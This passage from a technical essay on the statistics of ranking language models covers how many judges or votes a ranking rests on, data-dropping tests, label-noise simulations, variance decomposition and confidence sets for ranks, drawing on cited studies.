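independent judges. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on whether one sentence follows from another and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, although independent errors would almost never coincide like that. With this correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the panel's worth above 2.6.

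Adding judges from different model families helps more than adding prompts for the same model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data for online shops. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed every individual judge.

The panel in Han and Kim's study did not do as well. The majority vote of their five judges had a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, better than three of the judges but worse than Haiku and Flash-Lite. A panel can thus protect against a bad choice of judge while doing worse than the best one, though it took human labels to show that Haiku and Flash-Lite were the best.

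Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of judges on a panel altered 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families. Each outcome is a verdict on a single comparison, so the effect on a ranking could be much smaller.

Agreement between judges is a limited check on a result. Human voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite both matched that preference on 22 pairs, and both were wrong about the same remaining pair. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Accepting Luna's conclusions only when Haiku agreed removed most of Luna's errors, leaving seven correct conclusions out of eight, but left the other 15 pairs undecided.

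Even unanimous judges often disagree with a human voter. In an Arena study that Han and Kim describe, when all 12 judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. Each comparison had only one vote, so some of those voters may have had unusual taste. Han and Kim's judges shared far fewer errors when the votes for each pair of models were pooled, which suggests that unusual votes explain much of the disagreement.

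Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence also makes a result look too certain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. It also shows that counting votes separately can lead to a different conclusion from a test that treats each pair of answers as one observation, however many judges assessed it. Han and Kim recommend checking judges against a small set of human labels from the same task, which can reveal errors the judges share.

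## How can one measure how easily a ranking is overturned?

The simplest measure is the smallest number of items that would have to be relabelled to reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 items on a 1,000-item test. If A loses a mark and B gains one each time an item is relabelled, the lead shrinks by two, so ten items produce a tie and 11 put B ahead. If A loses a mark but B's answer is still wrong, 21 items are needed to put B ahead.

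Anyone with the two models' marks can work out this number, but it describes the worst case, in which every correction helps B. At the average error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found, a 1,000-item test has 33 wrong labels, three times as many as B needs, but correcting some of them could help A. Even if all 33 corrections moved the lead by two marks each, at least 22 would have to favour B for the ranking to change. If each correction were equally likely to help either model, that would happen about 4 percent of the time.

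In *Position*, Oh (2026) calculated the smallest share of datasets that must be removed to reverse the order of two models ranked by average score. Statisticians call this share the breakdown point. Suppose A beats B by 12 points on one dataset and loses by 1, 2, 2 and 3 points on four others. A is ahead on average, but removing the first dataset puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is 0.2. For averages, removing the datasets with the leader's largest leads first always gives the smallest share.

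Oh treated a value of 0.2 or less as fragile. Two other tests checked whether the leader won on more than 60 percent of datasets and whether its lead was large compared with the variation between datasets. Across ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three tests. On MMLU, failures were most common among the ten best models, and using all 57 subjects instead of 7 barely changed how common failures were.

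### Finding the votes that matter most

Removing votes from a leaderboard like Chatbot Arena is more complicated, because the Bradley–Terry model fits all the scores together, so each vote can affect every model's score. It is also impossible to try every combination, since there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000.

Huang and colleagues use an approximation to find a promising set of votes, then check it exactly:

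1. Fit the scores with a weight of 1 on every vote. Setting a vote's weight to 0 would remove it.
2. Choose two models and estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between their scores.
3. Select the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, up to a chosen share of the data.
4. Remove those votes, fit the scores again and see whether the models have changed places.

The estimate in step 2 comes from calculus. It measures how fast the gap changes as a vote's weight starts to fall, and assumes that the change continues at that rate until the weight reaches 0. For one vote,

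change in gap ≈ −c(y − p)

Here y is 1 if the first model in the vote won and 0 if it lost, p is its probability of winning under the fitted scores, and c depends on which models met and how much other data there is on them. Removing a surprising result therefore changes the gap most. If a leading model had a 95 percent chance of beating a weak one, y − p is 0.05 for a win and −0.95 for a loss, so removing the loss changes the gap 19 times as much as removing a win.

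To test whether the top five could change, the program compares models inside the top five with models outside it, starting with the closest pair, and stops when it finds a reversal. With about 50,000 votes, this took under three minutes on a personal computer.

Because of the exact refit, every reversal the program reports is real. But it can miss reversals when several votes have a large effect together and none looks important alone, so the true minimum may be smaller than the number the program finds.

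### Two votes out of 57,477

The table shows how many votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change first place. WebDev Arena compares models that build web pages, and Search Arena compares models that search the web.

| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
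| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Judge model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, both much weaker models. When those votes were removed, GPT-4-0125-preview changed places with GPT-4-1106-preview, another version of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which version was originally first, but it must have been GPT-4-1106-preview, because removing a model's losses can only raise its rank.

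One of the two voters had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. In MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the research, senior author Tamara Broderick suggests that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

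On Chatbot Arena, it took fewer removed votes to change first place when the votes came from humans than when they came from a judge model. The reverse was true on MT-Bench, so human votes were not consistently more fragile.

MT-Bench's ranking was much harder to overturn than the arenas' rankings, perhaps because its questions were written to separate models and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Rankings are also harder to overturn when the gaps between models are larger. When Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they took out the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63, which is still only 0.1 percent of the votes.

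The percentages also make long leaderboards look more fragile than short ones. MT-Bench has six models, so if all pairs meet equally often, each model takes part in a third of the votes. On a leaderboard with 60 models, each takes part in a thirtieth. If a reversal requires removing the same share of one model's votes on both leaderboards, the percentage of all votes removed is ten times smaller on the longer one. Dividing by the number of votes that involve either of the two models would be fairer, especially since every vote removed in the Chatbot Arena tests involved at least one of the models that swapped.

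### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The two votes that matter most are unlikely to be lost by chance, so Huang and colleagues also removed 1 percent of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. First place on Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials, although each trial removed about 575 votes. It never changed on any other dataset, including the others in the table.

They reply that the two tests measure different things. Resampling votes at random shows how much a ranking would vary if the votes were independent draws from one population. Real votes may not meet that assumption, since the same person, or similar people, can vote on many prompts. Data dropping doesn't need the assumption. It checks whether the conclusion depends on a very small part of the data actually collected.

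This is a fair defence of the method, but the result does not measure how likely ordinary voting errors are to have put the wrong model first. The worst case is more realistic when someone chooses which votes to add or remove. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking. An operator who filters out suspicious votes also chooses which votes to remove, even with good intentions.

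### When the leaders are already tied

If removing two votes changes the leader, the top two models were almost certainly in a statistical tie already. Suppose two equally good models meet 2,000 times. The difference between their numbers of wins has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45, so a lead that two votes can overturn is much smaller than the variation expected by chance. Data dropping adds little evidence about which model is better, but it identifies individual votes to inspect and may persuade readers who ignore error bars.

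Arena also publishes ranks that take uncertainty into account. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. Even with these ranks, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes changed which models were in first place. This is not very surprising, because a model can fall just short of any cutoff. On WebDev Arena, one model was alone in first place, and changing that required removing 160 votes, or 1.5 percent.

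Data dropping is more informative when a lead is statistically certain but small. Suppose A wins 51 percent of its meetings with B:

| Meetings | A's lead in votes | Standard deviation from chance | Votes to remove for B to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 21 (2.1%) |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 316 | 2,001 (2.0%) |

More votes rule out luck as the explanation for a lead, but the share of votes needed to reverse it stays at about 2 percent. Earlier work by Broderick and colleagues suggested treating a finding as questionable if removing less than 1 percent of the data changes it, and Huang and colleagues repeat this rule in their conference slides. For a ranking, the rule mostly identifies small leads, and whether those matter depends on how the reader will use the ranking.

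### Flipping labels at random

Another approach is to estimate how often the labels are wrong, add errors at that rate and see how much the ranking changes. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this for a test of whether models resist harmful requests and notice cultural taboos in ten countries. Its judge model, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9 percent of 700 answers to harmful requests and 87.6 percent of 350 answers about taboos.

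Choi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, randomly flipping labels at rates based on these disagreements, and also tried higher rates. The average Spearman correlation with the original ranking was between 0.93 and 0.98, depending on the assumed rates.

Much of this stability is expected. Random flips at the same rate e for every model, like random errors in an answer key, shrink all the gaps between models by the same factor, here 1 − 2e, and leave the expected order unchanged. When e is 17.1 percent, each gap shrinks to about 66 percent of its original size. GPT-5.4 gave harmful answers to 47.1 percent of the requests and Gemini 3 Flash to 50.0 percent, so their gap would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.9. With 4,500 requests per model, random flips add a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points to the gap, so the two models would swap places in fewer than 1 percent of simulations.

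Suppose the judge wrongly labels 4 percent of all Gemini's answers as harmful but makes no mistakes about GPT-5.4's. Gemini's true rate would then be 46 percent, making it the safer model. This is plausible because the judge and GPT-5.4 come from the same developer, and some judges favour models from their own family. The simulation does not cover this case because it gives every model the same error rate. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out systematic bias.

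To represent this kind of systematic bias, a simulation has to give models different error rates. Making all the errors go in one direction isn't enough. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on how fast programs run, includes simulations in which every false label makes a program look slower, or every one makes it look faster, and all 12 models' scores still changed by nearly the same proportion. A simulation with different error rates can show how large the difference must be to reverse the order, but only new labels can show whether the real difference is that large.

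### Trying every defensible choice

Many disputed choices are between reasonable options. An evaluator might have two answer keys, three rubrics and five judges to choose from, which makes 30 combinations. Ranking the models under all of them shows which conclusions depend on the evaluator's choices. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, and Zhang's use of 12 judge prompts for HarmBench is a small example.

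Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 ways, all with the same answer key. Twenty-four of these combined four prompt formats with six orders of the answer options, and read the model's choice from the text it wrote. The other two instead used the option to which the model gave the highest probability.

Four models came first under at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Mixtral-8x7B ranked 11th under the standard configuration and first under another. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 31 and 89 percent.

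Two models won 24 of the 26 configurations, usually by about 100 items or more. Two others won once each, by one item and by three, so counting four possible winners makes the ranking seem more open than it was. Mixtral never scored above 66 percent, so it can only have won where the stronger models did unusually badly. It probably won in one of the two configurations based on probabilities, because Parupudi found that the scoring method mattered more than the prompt format or the order of the options. Someone who thinks that method is unsuitable for chat models can exclude those two configurations, which would probably make first place much more stable.

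The list of allowed choices therefore has to be justified as carefully as any single choice on it. Writing the list before seeing any results makes it harder to pick configurations that favour a particular conclusion. Adding ten near-copies of one prompt would change the share of configurations that a model wins, so that share is not a probability.

*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports a registered test that applied different permitted evaluation choices to the same stored predictions. The order of two models reversed in 13 of 57 checks, and most of these reversals were between models that were already statistically tied.

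### Splitting up the variance

A multiverse analysis shows that a ranking changes, but not what would make it stable. To find that out, researchers use generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to items, judges, prompts and reruns. The theory was developed in educational testing to separate differences between students from differences between examiners.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied it to rankings of AI systems. If every judge scores every model on every item, the error variance of one model's average score, for the purpose of comparing it with the others, is

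V = σ²(model × item)/I + σ²(model × judge)/J + σ²(model × item × judge)/(I·J) + σ²(rerun)/(I·J·R)

where I, J and R are the numbers of items, judges and runs. The model × item term is large if some models do relatively better on some items than on others. The model × judge term is large if judges disagree about which models are better. The third part covers disagreements that arise only on particular items. Human annotators or prompt wordings can take the place of judges, or have terms of their own.

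The formula has no term for a judge's strictness or an item's difficulty, because both cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The difference between two models has variance 2V, so the smallest lead that stands out from chance at the usual 95 percent level is about

1.96 × √(2V)

Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each) from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions. The published results imply variances of roughly 0.29 for model × item, 0.029 for model × judge, 0.27 for model × item × judge and 0.12 for reruns. With 30 items, one judge and one run,

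V = 0.29/30 + 0.029 + 0.27/30 + 0.12/30 = 0.052

and the smallest detectable lead is 0.63 points. The table gives the results for other designs with a single run.

| Items | Judges | Scores per model | Smallest detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.18 |

Using ten times as many judges lowers the smallest detectable lead much more than using ten times as many items, for the same number of scores. With a single judge, one could not detect a lead below 0.47 even with unlimited items, because the model × judge variance is divided only by the number of judges.

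Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. The median was 0.17 points on the same scale, and all 17 were below 0.54, the smallest lead that one judge could detect with MT-Bench's 80 questions. But this limit applies to claims about judges in general, and a paper that claims only that GPT-4 prefers one model does not need to allow for disagreement between judges. Leaving out an outdated model, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate also reduced the disagreement among the nine judges considerably.

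Changing the scoring method made an even bigger difference. When Anand asked judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the model × judge variance was almost zero relative to the differences between models. That test had only 11 systems, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

A variance study can also overstate how consistent judges are. The service that relayed Anand's requests at first answered 99.8 percent of the repeats with a stored copy of the earlier answer, so the variance between reruns appeared to be zero.

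### Variance in scores and variance in ranks

Before using such results to judge a ranking, one should check which variance was split up. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a sample from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three judges and several wordings of the judge's prompt. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 percent.

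Those shares concern the average safety score, not the order of the models. Much of the 43.8 percent could come from some judges being stricter than others, which need not affect the ranking. Messing notes that the analysis omits a term for judges' reactions to particular models, which matter most for a ranking. The small share for prompt wording is compatible with Zhang's much larger effect on HarmBench scores, because the shares depend on the prompts, judges and items in the study.

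*CyclicJudge* (2026) provides some evidence that judges differ in more than strictness. It estimates the variance between judges separately for each model, and finds 0.95 for a Qwen model and 0.34 for a GPT model. If the judges differed only in strictness, the two figures would be about equal. However, the GPT model's lower variance may partly reflect its high average score of 8.7, since judges have less room to disagree near the top of a scale.

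Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests coding agents, addresses the order of models more directly. The leaderboard's published error bars count only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. They separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing used results for 17 models under six scaffolds to estimate how much a model's score varies with the scaffold, and found a standard deviation of 3.5 points. After Messing added this variation and allowed for the choice of tasks, the error bars overlapped in all 16 pairs.

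### Which method answers which question?

These methods can disagree about the same ranking without any of them being wrong. A ranking can stay the same after thousands of random label flips but reverse under a second judge, or it can stay the same under every judge but depend on a handful of votes. The table lists the method and data needed for each question. The last row is the relabelling test for systematic errors in an answer key.

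| Question | Method | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many labels would have to change to reverse two models? | Count the fewest relabelled items | Both models' marks on each item |
| Does the order depend on a few votes, and which ones? | Data dropping | Every individual vote |
| Could random labelling errors reverse the order? | Label-flip simulation | An estimate of the error rate |
| Does the order depend on which reasonable key, rubric or judge the evaluator picks? | Multiverse analysis | Scores under each combination |
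| Would more items, judges, annotators or prompts do most to settle the order? | Variance decomposition | A pilot study that crosses them |
| Do the labels favour one of the models? | Relabel a random sample and rescore | New labels from a more reliable source |

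## What do confidence intervals for ranks capture, and what do they leave out?

A benchmark includes only some of the items it could have, and a different selection might have ranked the models differently. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this sampling uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95 percent of such ranges contain the true value. Intervals can also be calculated for ranks, and on real leaderboards they are often wide. But the usual calculation assumes the labels are correct, so if they are wrong, a model's true rank can lie outside its interval.

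### Two models on the same items

Model A gets 62 percent of 500 items right and model B gets 60 percent. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of A's lead would be

√((0.62 × 0.38 + 0.60 × 0.40)/500) = 3.1 points

But they took the same test, and items that both got right or both got wrong do not affect the lead. If the models' results differ on 20 percent of the items, A won 55 of those 100 and B won 45. The paired standard error is

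√((0.20 − 0.02²)/500) = 2.0 points

The 95 percent interval for the lead then runs from −1.9 to 5.9 points, compared with −4.0 to 8.0 for separate tests. Both intervals include zero, so B could still be the better model. Showing that a 2-point lead is more than chance would take about 1,900 items with pairing and about 4,600 without.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in noise from pairing, or comparing two models question by question, "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. Pairing reduces noise because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. For HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models with scores near 50 percent must differ by 11 points to be told apart without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If each model also answers every question many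 times and its scores are averaged, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough. Averaging helps because a model's answers vary between attempts, and in most of Wang's comparisons this variation added more noise than the choice of questions did.

Leaderboards usually show one error bar per model, which hides the benefit of pairing. Readers who call two models tied whenever their error bars overlap would need a lead of about 8.5 points to separate A from B, instead of the 3.9 points needed in a paired comparison.

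The bootstrap is another way to get the interval. A program draws 500 items at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates A's lead on that draw. After thousands of draws, the middle 95 percent of the leads gives the interval. Both models must be scored on the same draw, or the benefit of pairing is lost.

Related items also need to be drawn together. Some reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. If the 500 items come from 100 passages with five questions each, and the models' differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 3.0 points. Drawing whole passages instead of single questions accounts for this correlation. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions together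 with all their paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small, which means the intervals should be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### From differences to a range of ranks

A rank confidence set is the range of ranks that the data do not rule out for a model. Building one takes three steps:

1. Calculate an interval for the difference between every pair of models.
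2. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, count one model as better. Otherwise, leave the pair undecided.
3. For each of the K models, calculate

best possible rank = 1 + number of models shown to be better

worst possible rank = K − number of models shown to be worse

The table does this for five models on a 500-item test, with a standard error of 2 points for every difference. The last three columns differ only in how large a lead must be to count.

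| Model | Score | No correction (3.9 points) | Valid for one model (5.0 points) | Valid for all five (5.6 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.0 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 70.0 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 65.8 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 64.0 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| E | 57.0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For model C in the fourth column, A's lead of 5.2 points is large enough to show that A is better, but B's lead of 4.2 points is not. Only A is shown to be better than C and only E is shown to be worse, so C's rank is between 2 and 4.

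The thresholds must be stricter because each extra comparison is another chance to mistake luck for a real lead. If all five models were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false lead about 29 percent of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons. One model's set involves four comparisons, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.50 standard errors. The sets for all five models involve ten comparisons, which raises it to 2.81.

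The choice between the last two columns depends on whether the reader picked the model before or after seeing the ranking. A developer who planned to check one particular model can use the set that is valid for a single model. Someone who looks at whichever model came first needs the sets that are valid for all models at once, because the top model has probably had some luck. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) make the same distinction in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*.

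Bonferroni's correction is strict on a long leaderboard. With Arena's 90,951 pairs, a lead would have to exceed about five standard errors to count as statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's method, which applies the full correction to the clearest difference and a slightly milder one to each that follows. It can separate more pairs at the same overall risk of a false lead. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) instead simulate how large the largest chance difference is likely to be. Their method accounts for comparisons that share a model, such as A against B and A against C.

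### Why not bootstrap the ranks directly?

Ranking the models again on each bootstrap draw and reporting the middle 95 percent of each model's ranks is simpler, but it can fail because ranks are whole numbers that jump when two scores cross (Chandra and Xie, 2025, *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*). The usual bootstrap theory does not cover such jumps.

The failure is worst when many models are nearly equal. If 100 models have true differences that are tiny compared with the noise in their scores, and their errors are independent, the model that comes first could have any true rank from 1 to 100. But the bootstrap resamples the same lucky results, so it would give that model a range of about 1st to 35th, which would contain its true rank only about a third of the time. Across all 100 models, the "95 percent" ranges would contain the true rank about 74 percent of the time. Ranges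 built from pairwise differences avoid this error, because nearly all the pairs would remain undecided.

### The probability of being best

Some leaderboards report the probability that each model is the best. HUMAINE, for example, reports 95.6 percent for its leading model. This is a posterior probability, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption about how large differences between models usually are.

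In the five-model table, a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, gives A about a 69 percent chance of being best, B 31 percent and C less than 1 percent. These figures are easier to use than "A ranks between 1 and 3", but they depend on the prior. With A and B at 62 and 60 percent, the flat prior gives an 84 percent chance that A is better. If experience suggests that such models usually differ by only about a point, a prior reflecting this lowers the chance to 67 percent. Chandra and Xie note that there is no agreed prior for ranks, and that ranges based on posterior probabilities can contain the true rank less often than their stated probability.

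The probability of being best also depends on which models are on the list. If a sixth model scored 71, the same as A, A's chance of being best would drop from 69 to about 42 percent, even though we had learned nothing new about A.

### Real leaderboards

Neuhof and Benjamini built rank confidence sets for 15 models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers per model as independent, each model got a single rank. But those answers came from 5,700 questions, and when they treated each subject's average as one observation instead, the ranges of possible ranks overlapped, and three models could have been fourth.

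Treating the prompt wordings as the observations again separated the models clearly. The subjects therefore added much more uncertainty than the wordings did, even when Neuhof and Benjamini cut the wordings to 57 to match the number of subjects. In 27 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three.

Which version is right depends on what the ranking is for. It needs to allow for other subjects only if MMLU is taken as a guide to knowledge beyond these 57, and for that purpose the test has 57 observations rather than 570,000. Questions can also be related in less obvious ways. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found items whose results remained linked after accounting for the models' abilities. Such items provide less information than the same number of independent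 ones.

A difference between models can also be certain but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore tried counting one model as better only if the data showed a lead of more than 2 points. Under this rule, they found overlapping rank ranges even when they treated every answer as a separate observation.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues allowed the ranking to depend on the prompt. They used votes from Arena, where prompts carry tags such as "code" or "creativity", and gave each model a Bradley–Terry score that rises or falls with each tag:

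score = base + sum of the adjustments for the prompt's tags

The table shows four of the ten models. Each cell gives the estimated rank for a prompt with only that tag, followed by the 95 percent range. The "Specificity" tag marks prompts that ask for something specific.

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
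| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Amazon Nova | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Most of the ranges are too wide to determine the models' order, but some reversals are clear. Grok-4 ranked last for a combination of tags typical of complex coding tasks and first for a creative combination, and in each case its range included only that rank. An overall ranking would average these results and give Grok-4 a position that fits neither kind of task.

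Each range in the table is valid on its own but not jointly with the others, so about five of the 100 ranges in the full results could miss the true rank. The researchers also split longer conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, which probably makes the ranges too narrow.

In a second analysis, with five older models, a version of GPT-4 was certain to rank first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens (word fragments). Beyond 1,127 tokens, any of the five could have had any rank. In the formula, each model's score changes linearly with prompt length, so uncertainty about the slope matters more as prompts get longer.

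### Which neighbours can be separated?

Ayyagari used a two-level bootstrap to test how many of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard the data could separate. Each of 20,000 draws sampled prompts at random, using the same prompts for both models, and then sampled one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt. A pair counted as separated if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in at least 95 percent of the draws. To see where the uncertainty came from, Ayyagari also varied the prompts and the runs separately.

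| Benchmark and judge | Unseparated pairs, prompts varied | Runs varied | Both varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

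Between two and seven of the nine pairs could not be separated, mostly because of which prompts the benchmark included. Almost as many would have remained unseparated if the judge had never changed its verdicts. Ayyagari tested each pair individually, and correcting for nine comparisons would leave the same number unseparated or more. The counts also depend on how closely matched these ten models are.

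Arena's specialised rankings can be even less certain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked at Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026. The first-place model had a range from 1 to 29, and the ranges of the top five contained 27 ranks on average.

### More items do not correct the labels

The intervals discussed so far describe how results would vary across other items labelled in the same way. Wang's formulas, for example, include the reference answer in the function that scores a response, so they have no term for the chance that the reference answer is wrong.

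Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points under a benchmark's answer key, but only because A shares some of the annotators' mistakes. With a correct key, B would lead by 1 point, so A's true lead is −1. On 500 items, the confidence interval for A's lead runs from −1.9 to 5.9, which includes the true value. On 10,000 items labelled by the same annotators, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.9, which excludes the true value and would lead readers to conclude with high confidence that the wrong model is better.

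The same thing happens when one judge model supplies all the labels. Ayyagari's bootstrap varied only a judge's runs, so its intervals leave out the disagreements between judges that reordered up to 13 of the 45 model pairs on Arena-Hard. Sargent and colleagues simulated a leaderboard of ten models, using a reward model in place of human voters. When they used only the verdicts of a panel of judge models, at least one of the 45 pairs had a "90 percent" interval that almost never contained the true difference.

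### Resampling annotators and judges

The bootstrap can include this uncertainty if several judges or annotators have labelled the same items. Each draw then samples both items and judges at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the lead from the sampled judges' labels. Within each draw, the same judges must score every model so that differences in strictness cancel. For human annotators, a draw that selects a person should include all of that person's labels, because one person's habits affect many items.

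Anand's variance formula, without the terms for reruns and for disagreements limited to single items, gives the lead a standard error of

√(s² + τ²/J)

where s is the standard error due to the items, J is the number of judges, and τ is the standard deviation of the lead from one judge to another. For a 2-point lead on 2,000 items, s is about 1 point. If τ is 3 points and there are five judges, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 1.7 points, and the interval widens from about 0–4 to between −1.3 and 5.3.

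Resampling judges understates how much they differ when there are few of them. The standard deviation is about 11 percent too small with five judges and 29 percent too small with two. With one judge it is zero, because every draw selects the same judge. Resampling also can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share, because every draw contains it.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human votes are expensive and judge verdicts are cheap. Prediction-powered ranking combines them by using a small number of human votes to estimate the judge's error and subtract it. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to rank confidence sets. For a model's win rate θ, the estimate is

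θ̂ = (λ/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λf(xⱼ))

The first sum covers N comparisons that only the judge assessed, and f is 1 if the judge picked the model and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers n comparisons that a person also assessed, and y is the person's vote. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and when λ is 0 the estimate uses only the human votes.

For example, a judge prefers model A in 58 percent of 10,000 comparisons. On another 500 comparisons, the judge prefers A in 57 percent and people prefer it in 51 percent, so the judge overstates the preference for A by 6 points. With λ at 1, the estimate is 58 − 6, or 52 percent.

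The judge's average error cancels for any λ, but the precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and voters agree on individual comparisons. The table gives the standard error of A's win rate in this example, in percentage points.

| Judge and voter disagree on | Human votes only | Judge at full weight (λ = 1) | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of comparisons | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 (λ = 0.39) |
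| 10% of comparisons | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 (λ = 0.77) |

When the judge disagrees with 30 percent of human votes, relying fully on it is worse than ignoring it. Giving the judge the best weight improves precision only as much as collecting 18 percent more human votes would. At 10 percent disagreement, the gain equals that from collecting well over twice as many votes. The method is most useful where judges predict individual votes well.

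Chatzi and colleagues estimate all the win rates together and use them to build rank confidence sets that are valid for all models at once, provided there are enough human votes. Their method doesn't assume anything about how well the judge agrees with people. In their tests on Chatbot Arena votes, confidence sets based only on a judge's verdicts were often inconsistent with human preferences, while sets corrected with human votes were more likely to contain the human ranking.

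That method assumes the comparisons were chosen independently of earlier votes. Arena-style sites often choose them adaptively, for example by showing leading models more often. Sargent and colleagues allow for this by dividing each human vote's contribution by the probability that the site would show that pair. They simulated 10,000 votes under a sampling rule designed to find the best model. Their method identified that model with the required confidence in 52 percent of trials using the votes alone, and in 74 percent when it also used the judges' verdicts. In a test with another sampling rule, adding the verdicts shrank the average range only from 2.07 ranks to 1.87. A reward model again supplied the votes, so the gains could differ with real voters.

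Both methods treat the human votes as the truth, so whoever runs the leaderboard still has to choose the voters. If crowdworkers supply the 500 votes, the result estimates the crowdworkers' ranking, no matter how many judge verdicts go into it. If the crowdworkers favour long answers and the judge does not, the correction moves the ranking towards models that write long answers.

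## Are safety and alignment rankings more fragile than capability rankings?

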